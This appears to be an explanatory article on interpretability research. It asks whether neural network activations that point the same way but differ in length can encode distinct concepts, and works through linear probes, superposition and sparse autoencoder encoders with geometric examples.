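# Can neural network activations that share a direction but differ in magnitude hide distinct concepts?

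## Background: activations, feature directions and magnitude

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain how a neural network arrives at its output by examining the numbers it computes along the way. Many of their methods describe the network's internal state as a sum of vectors in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and treat each vector's direction as one concept, such as Arabic script or a favourable film review. Researchers have mostly interpreted a vector's length as a measure of how strongly the concept is present. The geometry doesn't require this interpretation, and length could also indicate which of two concepts is present.

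### Activations and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token position, the network computes a list of numbers called an activation at each layer. An activation with 512 entries is a point in a 512-dimensional space or, equivalently, an arrow from the origin to that point.

In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, one such vector runs through the whole network at each position. Each layer computes an output from this vector and adds it back. Işık (2026) writes this step as y = x + z in *Linear Representation Hypothesis & Superposition*, where x is the old vector, z is the layer's output and y is the vector the next layer receives. The running total is called the residual stream. Normalisation layers rescale it to a standard size before most computations use it, which complicates any account in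 which the vector's length matters.

Interpreting an activation one entry at a time mostly fails, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions, which are combinations of entries and need not line up with any single neuron.

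### Directions as concepts

A feature direction is a unit vector (an arrow of length one) that researchers take to represent one concept. The classic example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that represent single words. The vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen", as if adding one fixed vector changed male to female. How well such arithmetic works depends on the test. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on an early collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

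When a concept is known in advance, researchers usually find its direction with a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the concept from activations. A linear probe compares a weighted sum of the entries with a threshold, so its weights form a direction. A small transformer that learned to predict moves in the board game Othello stores the board linearly, but by which player owns each stone rather than by the stone's color. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence that the network didn't store the board linearly. Accuracy rose to 99% when Neel Nanda and colleagues instead probed for whether the stone belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

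A failed probe may only show that the researcher chose the wrong concept. A successful probe shows that someone outside the network can recover the information, which Lee and colleagues stress is a separate claim from the network using it. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread gives a toy case in which the network's features are pairings of a colour and a shape. A linear probe for "red" would succeed, though the network has no feature for red alone. To test whether the network uses the information, researchers change the activation along the direction and check whether the output changes to match.

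The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Smith (2024) distinguished a weak form, in which some concepts have directions, from a strong form, in which all or the vast majority do. He considered the weak form well supported but the strong form much more speculative, because finding many concepts that have directions gives little evidence about whether the rest do. He later wrote that he had been too cautious and that "is wrong" would have made a better title.

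The strong form has counterexamples. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Their interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicate that those models use the circles for calendar arithmetic. Closer to the present question, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small recurrent networks that distinguish the items of a sequence by order of magnitude rather than by direction. No counterexample can refute the weak form, because a defender can always answer that the concept in question was not one of the "some". Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a specific model, layer and dataset. Claims about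 magnitude need to be equally specific, since a result from one small recurrent network does not automatically hold for a transformer.

A 512-dimensional space has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but language models appear to distinguish far more concepts than that. A proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular. This causes interference, because the presence of one feature looks like the faint presence of others. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and reconstruct them. When the features were often active together, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When the features were rarely active, and so rarely interfered with each other,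 networks with a nonlinear output stored extra features despite the interference.

### Two quantities that both go by "magnitude"

Call the activation h. Its norm, r, is its ordinary Euclidean length: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing h by r leaves a unit vector u, so any nonzero activation splits into a length and a direction:

h = r·u

This describes the vector as a whole and involves no concepts. The second description does. Bricken and colleagues write an activation as a fixed offset b plus a weighted sum of feature directions:

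h ≈ b + c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + c₃d₃ + …

Each d is a unit vector, and each c is a coefficient, which measures how strongly that direction is present. The sum is sparse, meaning that for any given input nearly all the coefficients are zero. (Many papers call c the "activation" of the feature, which invites confusion with h.)

An activation's norm can differ from its coefficient along a feature direction. For example, let the direction for "cat" be (1, 0) and the direction for "happy" be (0, 1), with no offset.

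| Activation h | Coefficient of "cat" | Coefficient of "happy" | Norm r | Unit vector u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 3 | 4 | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| (3, 0) | 3 | 0 | 3 | (1, 0) |
| (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 5 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (6, 8) | 6 | 8 | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

Between (3, 4) and (3, 0), the "cat" coefficient stays at 3 while the norm drops from 5 to 3. The activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) have equal norms but different coefficients. Only (3, 4) and (6, 8) point the same way, and the norm and both coefficients double from one to the other. Two activations therefore differ only in magnitude when the whole vector h is scaled up or down. A feature's magnitude is the size of just one term in the sum, so it can differ between activations that point in different directions.

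In superposition, feature directions can overlap, so projecting an activation onto a feature's direction can give the wrong coefficient. If "happy" moves to (0.6, 0.8), it is still a unit vector but now overlaps with "cat". An activation with coefficients 3 for "cat" and 5 for "happy" is then (3, 0) + (3, 4) = (6, 4). Projecting it onto the "cat" direction gives 6, twice the true coefficient, because "happy" contributes 3. A probe with weights (1, −0.75) gives zero for the "happy" direction, so it returns the correct value, 6 − 3 = 3. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) also uses a cat-and-happy pair to distinguish representation vectors, which put a feature into the activation, from probe vectors, which read it out and can point in a different direction.

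The norm still depends on the coefficients taken together. If the directions are orthogonal and there is no offset, the squared norm equals the sum of the squared coefficients. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, extend this to directions that overlap slightly. If no two of n directions have an inner product larger than ε in absolute value, the squared norm differs from the sum of the squared coefficients by at most a fraction ε(n − 1) of that sum. This guarantee is weak. With 4,096 directions, ε would have to stay below about 0.00024 for the norm to set any upper limit on the coefficients, and the directions in dictionaries in use overlap far more than that. Even with orthogonal directions and no offset, many different sets of coefficients give the same norm.

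### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

Probes need a concept chosen beforehand. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does not. It is a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. Its encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix of weights and adds a bias, producing one number for each dictionary entry, or latent. A nonlinearity, in the basic version a ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero; what remains are the coefficients. The decoder multiplies each coefficient by that latent's direction and adds up the results, together with an offset, to give a reconstruction ĥ. Training adjusts all the weights to reduce

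‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …)

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a sparsity penalty whose weight, λ, the researcher sets. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs in this way on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents. The training objective makes no reference to what the model goes on to do with an activation, so any effect of a latent on the model's output has to come from a separate test. The penalty also leaves a mark on the coefficients. Since it charges for their size, it pulls them below the values that would rebuild the activation best, a bias that Lee, Davies and colleagues give as the reason one widely used set of SAEs adopted a different penalty.

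### The usual reading of a coefficient

A coefficient of 6 rather than 2 could mean slightly different things. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the field's early hope that each direction would be a single concept and its magnitude "something like intensity or confidence". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a "furriness" direction on which an input can score high or low. Bau (2024), in *Geometry of Distributed Representations*, describes a dog-head feature that is zero for most photographs and could grow large when a picture has many dogs in it. Furriness is a degree and the number of dogs is a count, while confidence would be high for one dog in plain view.

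The best-documented early case fits the view that magnitude reflects confidence. Bricken and colleagues found a latent for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data. Arabic script accounted for 25% of the tokens where the latent was barely active and 98% of those where its coefficient exceeded 5. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text, especially where the coefficient had been larger. This is good evidence about what high activations mean, but it is less conclusive about low ones. Three quarters of the tokens where the latent was barely active were not Arabic script, and these activations could reflect either weak or mistaken evidence of Arabic or a second meaning. The model also had only one layer, so a larger coefficient has a larger effect on the output almost by construction. Bricken and colleagues concede that the argument is not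 conclusive for deeper models.

This reading relies on an assumption that Chris Olah spelled out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). He argued that researchers had been using "linear" to mean both that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense. The second claim requires that features combine by addition and that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of its feature. Each direction then has one fixed meaning, whatever the activation's magnitude. Olah thought interpretability would change little if features turned out not to be one-dimensional, but he wrote that losing mathematical linearity would send researchers "back to the drawing board".

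*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) argues that some features are exceptions to the scaling rule. In these "value-coding" features, each position along the direction stands for a particular value, such as a coordinate, so half the length means a different place rather than half as much of the same one. Elhage and colleagues sketch a more extreme scheme, which packs two numbers between 0 and 1 into a single number. The range is divided into three bands. The band records the first number roughly, and the position within the band records the second exactly. For example, 0.7 and 0.4 become 0.8, which is four tenths of the way up the top band. Even a smoothed version with three bands loses less information than keeping one of the numbers or averaging them. Elhage and colleagues doubt that large models do this widely, and they expect researchers could decode such a scheme where it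 occurs, unless a model carries out complex computation without ever unpacking the numbers.

If an activation's magnitude can determine which concept it represents, and not only how strongly, then two activations can point in the same direction but represent different concepts. A list of active directions would not show the difference.

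## When two concepts share a direction: definitions and geometry

In magnitude coding, a network represents distinct concepts with different lengths along one ray (the half-line from the origin in a given direction). Two activations that point in the same or nearly the same direction can also differ in length for other reasons. The longer one may represent the same concept more strongly, or it may have more features active.

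### Three cases that look alike

Coefficients of 2 and 6 along the Arabic-script direction are usually both taken to mean Arabic script, with different degrees of confidence. Under magnitude coding, 2 could mean Arabic script and 6 something unrelated. We cannot tell these cases apart from the activations alone, because in both h = c·d and only the coefficient c changes.

The norm can also grow because more features are active. Suppose k features have orthogonal directions and coefficients of 1, with no offset. The squared norm is the sum of the squared coefficients, which is k, so the norm is √k. An activation with four active features is therefore twice as long as an activation with one, though no feature in it is stronger.

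Adding a feature also turns the vector. Cosine similarity, the inner product of two vectors divided by both their norms, measures how closely their directions match, and equals 1 when they point the same way. The cosine similarity between a sum of k features and the same sum with one more is k/(√k·√(k+1)), or √(k/(k+1)). Going from one feature to two turns the vector by 45 degrees, from four to five by about 27, and from 100 to 101 by less than 6. A researcher who counts any cosine above 0.99 as "the same direction" would therefore start to overlook added concepts once 50 features are active.

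Exactly equal directions are more informative. If the feature directions are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others), one activation can be a multiple of another only if every coefficient is multiplied by the same factor. Superposition allows exceptions. Suppose "cat" is at (1, 0), "happy" is at (0, 1) and a third feature, "purring", is at (0.71, 0.71). An activation with "cat" and "happy" at 1 each is (1, 1), which has the same direction as "purring" alone and is 1.4 times as long.

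Such coincidences need either strongly overlapping directions or many active features. A weighted sum of n directions cannot cancel to zero if ε(n − 1) is below 1, where ε is the largest overlap between any two of them; this follows from the bound on the norm given earlier. If ε is 0.1, two activations with at most ten active features between them can share a direction only if the same features are active in the same proportions. Even then, the longer activation could mean either more of the same thing or something else.

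### A worked example on one ray

Let d be a unit vector, and suppose two concepts, A and B, never occur together. The activation is d when A is present, 3d when B is present and 0 when neither is present. The coefficient along d, written x, is therefore 1, 3 or 0.

The cosine similarity of A and B is 3/(1 × 3) = 1, the highest possible value. A and B become identical when rescaled to unit length, so any method that rescales activations this way before comparing them can't tell them apart. A linear probe without a bias can't separate them either. For any weights w, its score w·h for B is three times its score for A, so both concepts fall on the same side of zero.

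A threshold solves half of the problem. Asking whether x exceeds 2 picks out B, and asking whether x exceeds 0.5 picks out the inputs that contain either concept. But no single threshold on a linear score picks out A alone. Suppose that some score s(h) = w·h + b were positive for A and zero or below for the other two. A lies a third of the way from the absent point to B, so

s(A) = ⅔·s(absent) + ⅓·s(B) ≤ 0

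which contradicts the assumption. The argument holds in any number of dimensions, because the set of points on one side of a flat boundary is convex: it contains everything between any two of its members. Passing the score through a single increasing function does not help either. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* includes a proof that whenever a bias and an increasing activation function separate the inputs with a feature from those without it, a plain threshold on the linear score already does so.

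More than one linear score is enough to detect A, however. The combination ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) equals 0, 1 and 0 at the three points, so two neurons and a weighted sum of their outputs detect A. A classifier can also compute a linear score for each of the three classes and pick the highest. With scores of 0 for absent, x − 0.5 for A and 2x − 2.5 for B, it picks the correct class at all three points. A language model's output step has this form, since it computes a linear score for every possible next token and gives the highest-scoring token the highest probability. The scores need their constants, or a fixed component of the activation that has the same effect, because otherwise the class with the highest score at x = 1 would also have the highest score at x = 3.

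| Readout | Absent (x = 0) | A (x = 1) | B (x = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity with d | undefined | 1 | 1 |
| Sign of a linear score without bias | zero | same as B | same as A |
| Threshold: x above 2 | no | no | yes |
| ReLU(x) − 1.5·ReLU(x − 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Highest of three linear scores with biases | absent | A | B |

A researcher who uses an ordinary yes-or-no linear probe to look for A could therefore conclude that the layer holds no information about A, even though a probe with one more neuron would have recovered it perfectly.

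Some definitions require more than separation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* distinguishes linear representation, in which the activation is a weighted sum of feature vectors, from linear accessibility, in which a linear probe recovers each feature's value to within a small error. With the vectors d and 3d, A and B satisfy the first condition but not the second. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) uses a similar condition that allows the probe a bias and requires a small error on every input. It contrasts this with separability by a flat boundary, which does not ensure that a network can easily use a feature. If the probe should return 1 when the concept is present and 0 otherwise, the best probe for B is x/3 − 1/6, which is never off by more than 1/6. The best probe for A is the constant 1/2, which is always off by 1/2.

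These failures depend on A and B being exactly aligned. Two concept vectors can have a cosine similarity of 0.99 and still be perfectly readable. For example, suppose p, q and e are orthogonal unit vectors, and the network represents one concept by p + 10e and the other by q + 10e. The large shared part makes the vectors nearly parallel, but a probe along p returns 1 for the first concept and 0 for the second. Both vectors have the same norm, so the probe doesn't rely on magnitude to distinguish them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* gives a fuller version of this construction that works for very large numbers of features. The construction requires long vectors, because if the representation vectors and the probes all have length 1, accurate readout requires the vectors of different features to be nearly orthogonal. A high cosine between two concept vectors is therefore weak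 evidence that the network distinguishes the concepts by length.

### What "direction" and "length" depend on

Whether two activations share a direction depends on the zero point, and many analyses move it by subtracting an average activation before comparing anything. If A is at d and B is at 3d, the two are equally common, and the average covers only them, then the average is 2d. Subtracting it moves A to −d and B to +d, so their cosine similarity drops from 1 to −1. A method that compares only directions could therefore distinguish A from B after the subtraction but not before.

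Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers should state which changes of coordinates a claim about representations must hold under. Rotating the space and rescaling it uniformly preserves cosines but not norms. An arbitrary invertible linear map preserves neither, though it keeps straight lines straight. The lengths 1 and 3 in the example therefore depend on the choice of units, but A stays a third of the way from the absent point to B under every invertible linear map and every shift of the origin. A claim of magnitude coding is more robust when stated in terms of this relative position, which is all the convexity proof uses.

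The absolute length of some vectors in a transformer doesn't affect what the model computes. The attention mechanism, which moves information between token positions, takes inner products between vectors called queries and vectors called keys. Doubling every key and halving every query leaves these products unchanged. Yao and colleagues conclude that a quantity that changes under such a rewriting is a property of how the weights are written down, not of the model's function. A key's norm of 5 is therefore meaningless by itself, though a 1:3 ratio between the norms of two keys could still matter.

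Even a single study can treat length in two ways. Yao and colleagues discuss work by Arditi and colleagues, who computed a vector associated with refusals in language models. In one experiment they added the vector to activations at its original length, so its length affected the result. In another they rescaled it to unit length and removed that direction from the activations, so only its direction mattered. Both experiments worked and were used as evidence for a single refusal direction. For A and B, the two interventions would give very different information. Removing d would erase both concepts without revealing that there were two, whereas adding 2d would turn A into B.

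### Whether a shared ray breaks the linear representation hypothesis

In a July 2024 note for Anthropic, Olah explains that the two properties by which he defined a linear representation, addition and scaling, also constrain features with several dimensions. If the weekdays lie on a circle around the origin, every point on the ray from the origin through Tuesday means Tuesday at some intensity, so changing the meaning to Wednesday requires changing the angle. Scaling all the points down together shrinks the whole circle to zero.

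If A and B are distinct concepts, putting them on one ray violates the scaling property, because tripling A produces B. Addition is less of a problem, because both vectors can be added to those of unrelated features, and A and B occurring together would give a magnitude of 4, which no other concept uses. If a third concept had magnitude 4, the sum would be ambiguous. Olah also considered requiring that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity up to some noise, though he wasn't confident that this belonged in the definition. A fails this condition too, as the constant probe shows.

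In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, the revised version of their paper on calendar circles, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) ask instead how many dimensions a feature needs. They define a feature as a function that assigns a vector to each input in some subset of the inputs; the feature is active on that subset. A feature with several dimensions is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. A feature for the latitude and longitude of places might split in the first way, and a feature for dog breeds, each with its own direction, might split in the second. A feature that no rotation and shift can split in either way is irreducible, and they present the circle of weekdays as a likely example.

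Engels and colleagues illustrate a one-dimensional feature by assigning each integer token its own value, so the token "1" has length 1 and the token "3" has length 3. A and B have the same geometry, which Engels and colleagues count as one feature that takes several values. Their version of the superposition hypothesis could not treat A and B as two features, because it requires the vectors of different features to be nearly orthogonal, and A and B have the same direction. Their test for reducibility cannot separate A and B either, because a single dimension cannot be split further. A and B are therefore one-dimensional by the definition of Engels and colleagues but non-linear by Olah's, while a circle of weekdays can be multi-dimensional by their definition and still linear by Olah's.

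A defender of the linear representation hypothesis can avoid the violation by redescribing the features. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that whether a representation is linear depends on which features one chooses, and that even their non-linear constructions could pass as linear ones "with more exotic features". The defender can replace A and B with a single variable that takes the values 0, 1 and 3. That variable meets the definition of a value-coding feature in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, which requires only that a linear function of the activation approximates some real-valued quantity. Lee and colleagues list a magnitude-based representation, the layered "onion" code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks, among the counterexamples to the strong hypothesis. But that classification also depends on the choice of features. The geometry alone doesn't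 determine whether a ray represents two concepts or one variable.

### What would make A and B distinct concepts

Whether people have different names for A and B is a poor guide to what happens inside a network. Smith observes in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* that many apparently simple concepts "can be split up or combined arbitrarily". "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, and it's unclear whether "greyhound" is any less simple than "dog". Names can also be missing where a real distinction exists. Smith's example is a variable that counts the passes through a loop in some internal procedure. Its levels would matter to the computation without corresponding to anything in the input or output that a person would name.

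One could instead require that the length reveals which concept is present once the direction is fixed. If the coefficients for A cluster near 1 and those for B near 3, a threshold separates them. If they overlap heavily, the length carries little information about which concept is present, and something else in the activation must distinguish them if the network distinguishes them at all. Readable lengths are therefore necessary for magnitude coding but not sufficient, because a readable length could also measure the degree of a single concept, as a thermometer reading measures temperature.

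The third candidate is a difference in downstream effects, meaning that changing the coefficient from 1 to 3, with everything else fixed, should change what the network does. Taken literally, this is also too easy to meet, because nearly any feature that affects the output affects it more at a higher coefficient.

These criteria exclude little. Suppose one network puts "warm" at 1 and "hot" at 3 along a shared direction, while another puts "violin" at 1 and "gravel" at 3. In both cases, the concepts have different names, their lengths could be cleanly separated, and the predicted next words would change with the coefficient. Requiring A's effects to fade as B's effects replace them would not help either. As the temperature coefficient rises, the probability of the word "warm" can rise and then fall as "hot" overtakes it, and three linear scores are enough to produce that pattern.

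The cases differ in whether values between the levels have a meaning. On a temperature scale, a coefficient of 2 means something between warm and hot, and the order of the levels matters. If the levels represent a violin and gravel, there is no concept between them. At 2, the network might treat the input as one or the other, or produce a mixture of both. Swapping these two levels would lose nothing, as long as whatever reads them changed to match.

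| Criterion | "warm" at 1, "hot" at 3 | "violin" at 1, "gravel" at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| People use different names | yes | yes |
| The length reveals which is present | yes, if the lengths bunch | yes, if the lengths bunch |
| Changing the length changes the output | yes | yes |
| A length of 2 has a meaning in between | yes | no |

An interpretability method loses almost no information if it labels the word "hot" as "temperature, strength 3", but if it labels "gravel" as "violin, strength 3", the label is wrong despite being given with high confidence.

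Whether different magnitudes along one direction represent distinct concepts is best judged by how the network uses them. Smith, paraphrasing Wittgenstein, holds that the meaning of a feature is its use in the network. Without such a test, the division could be arbitrary, because any number can be cut into ranges and any range can be given a name. Latitude, for example, can be divided into "tropical", "temperate" and "polar". The network itself makes this division if later computations respond to the polar range in ways that differ in kind from their response to the tropical one. If they treat latitude as a quantity throughout, the researcher has imposed the division.

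*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes an experiment that illustrates the second outcome. The researchers trained a small network on pairs of the 1,000 most populous US cities to answer which quadrant one city lies in relative to the other, for example north-west. Linear probes recovered the map coordinates of cities they had not been trained on, explaining 98% of the variance. Keeping only the two coordinate directions in each city's representation reduced the network's accuracy from 97.9% to 93.2%, while removing just those two directions reduced it to 22.4%, about what guessing among four quadrants would give.

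Two cities in this network can differ mainly in their position along the east–west direction. They have different names, and their positions can be read from the activations and affect the answer. But the task only requires subtracting one coordinate from another, and accuracy falls when the coordinates are removed, which suggests that the network uses them for this subtraction. Dividing the direction into "Denver" and "Chicago" would label two points on a scale, and other cities could lie at any longitude between them.

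Establishing how a network uses a coefficient is harder than the reply suggests. ReLU neurons normally switch on at thresholds, so finding one that responds only when x exceeds 2 does not show that a new concept begins there. The neuron might respond to things hot enough to burn. Different parts of a network can also use the same coefficient differently. One neuron might use it as a quantity while two others together detect a middle range. A claim that a direction holds two concepts therefore has to specify the computation that uses the direction, as well as the model, layer and dataset that Lee and colleagues ask for. Smith found a similar problem in small language models. In the circuits that handle relative clauses, some sparse autoencoder features marked whether a noun was singular or plural. Naming those features from the inputs that activated them most strongly would have missed this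 role, because those inputs suggested a narrower one.

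## What sparse autoencoders can separate along one direction

A latent in a basic SAE computes a linear score and is active when the score exceeds zero, so it has the same limit as a linear probe with a threshold. Suppose again that the coefficient along a direction d is 1 for concept A, 3 for concept B and 0 when neither is present. No single latent can be active for A but inactive both for B and when neither is present. A whole SAE may still distinguish A from B, because it has many latents, each active latent has a coefficient, and in some encoders whether a latent is active also depends on the scores of other latents. Whether it does depends on the encoder, the solution that training finds, and which parts of the output an analyst keeps.

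### How the encoder limits each latent

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes an SAE's encoder in two steps. The encoder first computes a pre-activation for each latent, its score before the nonlinearity. It then replaces the list of pre-activations with the nearest list in some permitted set, an operation called projection. In a ReLU SAE, the permitted set contains every list without negative numbers, so the pre-activations (3, 2, −1) become (3, 2, 0). A TopK SAE also allows at most k nonzero entries. With k = 1, projection keeps only the largest entry, giving (3, 0, 0). A JumpReLU SAE leaves a pre-activation unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise outputs zero. *Projecting Assumptions* shows that this operation is the sum of two projections, a shifted ReLU and a shifted step function, rather than a single projection.

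A sparse autoencoder can only learn codes that its encoder can output, even if a better sparse code exists. The encoder's form also determines which shapes a latent's receptive field can take, where the receptive field is the set of activations on which the latent is active. For a latent to respond to only one concept, its receptive field must contain that concept's activations and exclude those of every other concept. Hindupur and colleagues conclude that each architecture comes with an implicit assumption about how the network arranges its concepts.

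A ReLU latent with weights w and bias b is active for every activation vector h where w·h + b is above zero. Its receptive field is a half-space, or everything on one side of a flat boundary. The threshold in a JumpReLU SAE moves this boundary but doesn't bend it. Both architectures therefore rely on each concept being separable from all the others by a flat boundary.

A TopK latent must also rank among the k largest. In the version that Hindupur and colleagues analyse, the encoder adds no bias after multiplying by the weights, so doubling the activation doubles every pre-activation without changing their ranking. Each latent's receptive field is therefore a union of pyramids that extend outward from the origin without limit, and such latents can only separate concepts that differ in angle. The concepts also need to have the same number of dimensions, because the encoder has the same number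 of latents, k, available for every input. In a test with five clusters that varied in between 6 and 126 dimensions, the TopK SAEs explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues give differing magnitudes as one reason a flat boundary may fail to isolate a concept. Their examples from earlier work include hierarchies of categories, the circular arrangement of weekdays, and the magnitude code that Csordás and colleagues found in small recurrent networks.

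### Six clusters at two distances

The test of magnitude uses artificial data in a plane. Six round clusters of points, each standing for a concept, are spaced 60 degrees apart around the origin, at distances that alternate between 1 and 3. The three far clusters form a triangle whose sides pass 1.5 from the origin, so the three near clusters lie inside it. A straight line can therefore separate any far cluster from the other five, but this is impossible for the near clusters.

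Hindupur and colleagues trained ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK SAEs on these points, as well as their own SpaDE architecture. Each SAE had 128 latents, and they varied how many were active at once. They scored how well a latent matched a concept by F1, which combines precision (the share of the points activating the latent that belong to the concept) with recall (the share of the concept's points that activate the latent). A latent that is active on all of one concept's points and no others has an F1 of 1.

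The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached an F1 of 1 for a far cluster but no more than 0.5 for a near one. A latent scores 0.5 if it is active on all of the near cluster and all of two others, since its precision is then one third. A half-plane whose edge passes through the origin produces this score when it points straight at a near cluster, because it also contains the two neighbouring far clusters. A better-placed edge would include only one of those neighbours and raise the score to 0.67, but SAEs are trained on reconstruction and sparsity, not F1.

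The TopK latents had middling scores for both kinds of cluster, which is more surprising because all six clusters differ in angle, as TopK requires. When many latents could be active, TopK had the lowest reconstruction error of the four architectures. Hindupur and colleagues attribute this to a solution that used two latents as perpendicular axes for all the data. Two axes describe a plane efficiently, but neither corresponds to one of the six concepts.

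No two clusters in this experiment lie on the same ray, so the angle alone identifies every cluster. The experiment shows that differing magnitudes can make half-space latents fail, but it doesn't test whether an SAE can separate concepts that differ only in magnitude.

### Distance to a prototype

SpaDE, short for Sparsemax Distance Encoder, scored 1 for both near and far clusters. Its encoder learns a point in activation space, called a prototype, for each latent. It computes the squared distance from the activation to each prototype and multiplies it by −γ, where γ is a learned positive number, so the nearest prototype has the highest score. The sparsemax function then replaces the scores with the closest list of non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Prototypes much farther away than the nearest one get exactly zero.

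The ray with A and B shows how this differs from a half-space. With prototypes at 0, 1 and 3 along d and γ = 1, the scores for A, at x = 1, are −1, 0 and −4. Sparsemax turns them into 0, 1 and 0, so only A's latent is active. For B, at x = 3, only the third latent is active. At x = 2, halfway between the concepts, the second and third latents each have a coefficient of one half. A's latent is active strictly between 0 and 2.25, which excludes both the absent case and B.

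Within any region where the same latents are active, SpaDE is equivalent to a ReLU SAE with weights and biases specific to that region. It can draw more complicated boundaries because these weights change between regions. However, its coefficients lose their usual meaning. They always add up to 1, so a longer activation cannot simply have a larger coefficient, and length instead affects which latents are active. If d were a temperature scale, SpaDE could divide it into "warm" and "hot" just as it separates A from B, so the division is not evidence that the network treats them as distinct concepts. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge that SpaDE can produce overly specialised latents. In the six-cluster experiment, grouping the points by their SpaDE codes split one cluster in two.

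Hindupur and colleagues also tried the four architectures on activations from DINOv2, a vision model, for ten classes of photographs. SpaDE had the most selective latents for every class, and for four classes, including the tench (a fish) and the French horn, its best latent had an F1 of 1. They interpret the uneven scores of ReLU and JumpReLU as differences in how linearly separable the classes are. Those differences could come from magnitude, but also from curved or scattered classes.

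### Lengths 0, 1 and 3

Along a ray, a latent's pre-activation changes linearly with the length x, so a ReLU latent can switch on or off only once. Two latents are enough to distinguish 0, A and B. If one switches on at 0.5 and the other at 2, neither is active at 0, one is active for A and both are active for B. If instead one switches on at 0.5 and the other switches off at 2, both are active only between those lengths, the range around A.

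Zhang, Lin and Lee (2026) prove the general rule in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex region that contains them. One ReLU latent can separate a concept from all the other data exactly when the concept's hull does not touch the hull of the other data. A group of ReLU latents that counts as active only when all its members are active needs only that the concept's hull contain none of the other data points. If A lies at 1 and the other data lie at 0 and 3, a group can isolate A but a single latent cannot, because the hull of 0 and 3 contains 1.

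Whether a TopK latent can isolate A depends on the biases. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) gives a general form of the SAE encoder that subtracts a pre-encoder bias from the activation before applying the weights and adds an encoder bias afterwards. Suppose three latents have pre-activations 0, x − 0.5 and 3x − 4 along the ray, and k = 1.

| Length x | Latent 1: 0 | Latent 2: x − 0.5 | Latent 3: 3x − 4 | Largest |
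|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (absent) | 0 | −0.5 | −4 | latent 1 |
| 1 (A) | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | latent 2 |
| 3 (B) | 0 | 2.5 | 5 | latent 3 |

A different latent has the largest pre-activation at each length. Latent 2 has the largest between 0.5 and 1.75, so a single TopK latent can isolate A, which no ReLU latent can do. Latent 1 has the largest at 0, but its coefficient there is 0, so nothing is active. Zhang and colleagues give a similar one-dimensional example with k = 2, in which a latent is active at −2 and at 2 but not at 0, so its receptive field is not a single interval.

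The selection of TopK latents is therefore strictly independent of length only when the encoder has no biases. Without biases, all pre-activations triple between A and B, so the same latents are selected. A pre-encoder bias is usually enough to break this pattern, because it moves the tips of the pyramids from the origin to the bias point. Two activations on one ray from the origin generally lie in different directions from a point off that line. Hindupur and colleagues mention that typical TopK SAEs include such a bias, so their description of TopK as purely angular is best read as referring to angles around the bias point.

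Costa and colleagues' MP-SAE behaves similarly, although its encoder works in several steps. At each step, it picks the dictionary direction that best matches what remains of the activation, then subtracts that direction's contribution. If the pre-encoder bias is zero, tripling the activation triples what remains at every step, so the encoder picks the same latents in the same order and triples their coefficients.

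### What training favours

Training may not produce an encoder that separates A from B, even if one exists. One latent with decoder direction d and coefficients of 0, 1 and 3 reconstructs all three activations perfectly. The ReLU and TopK examples above that separate the concepts either reconstruct the activations less accurately or have a larger sparsity penalty.

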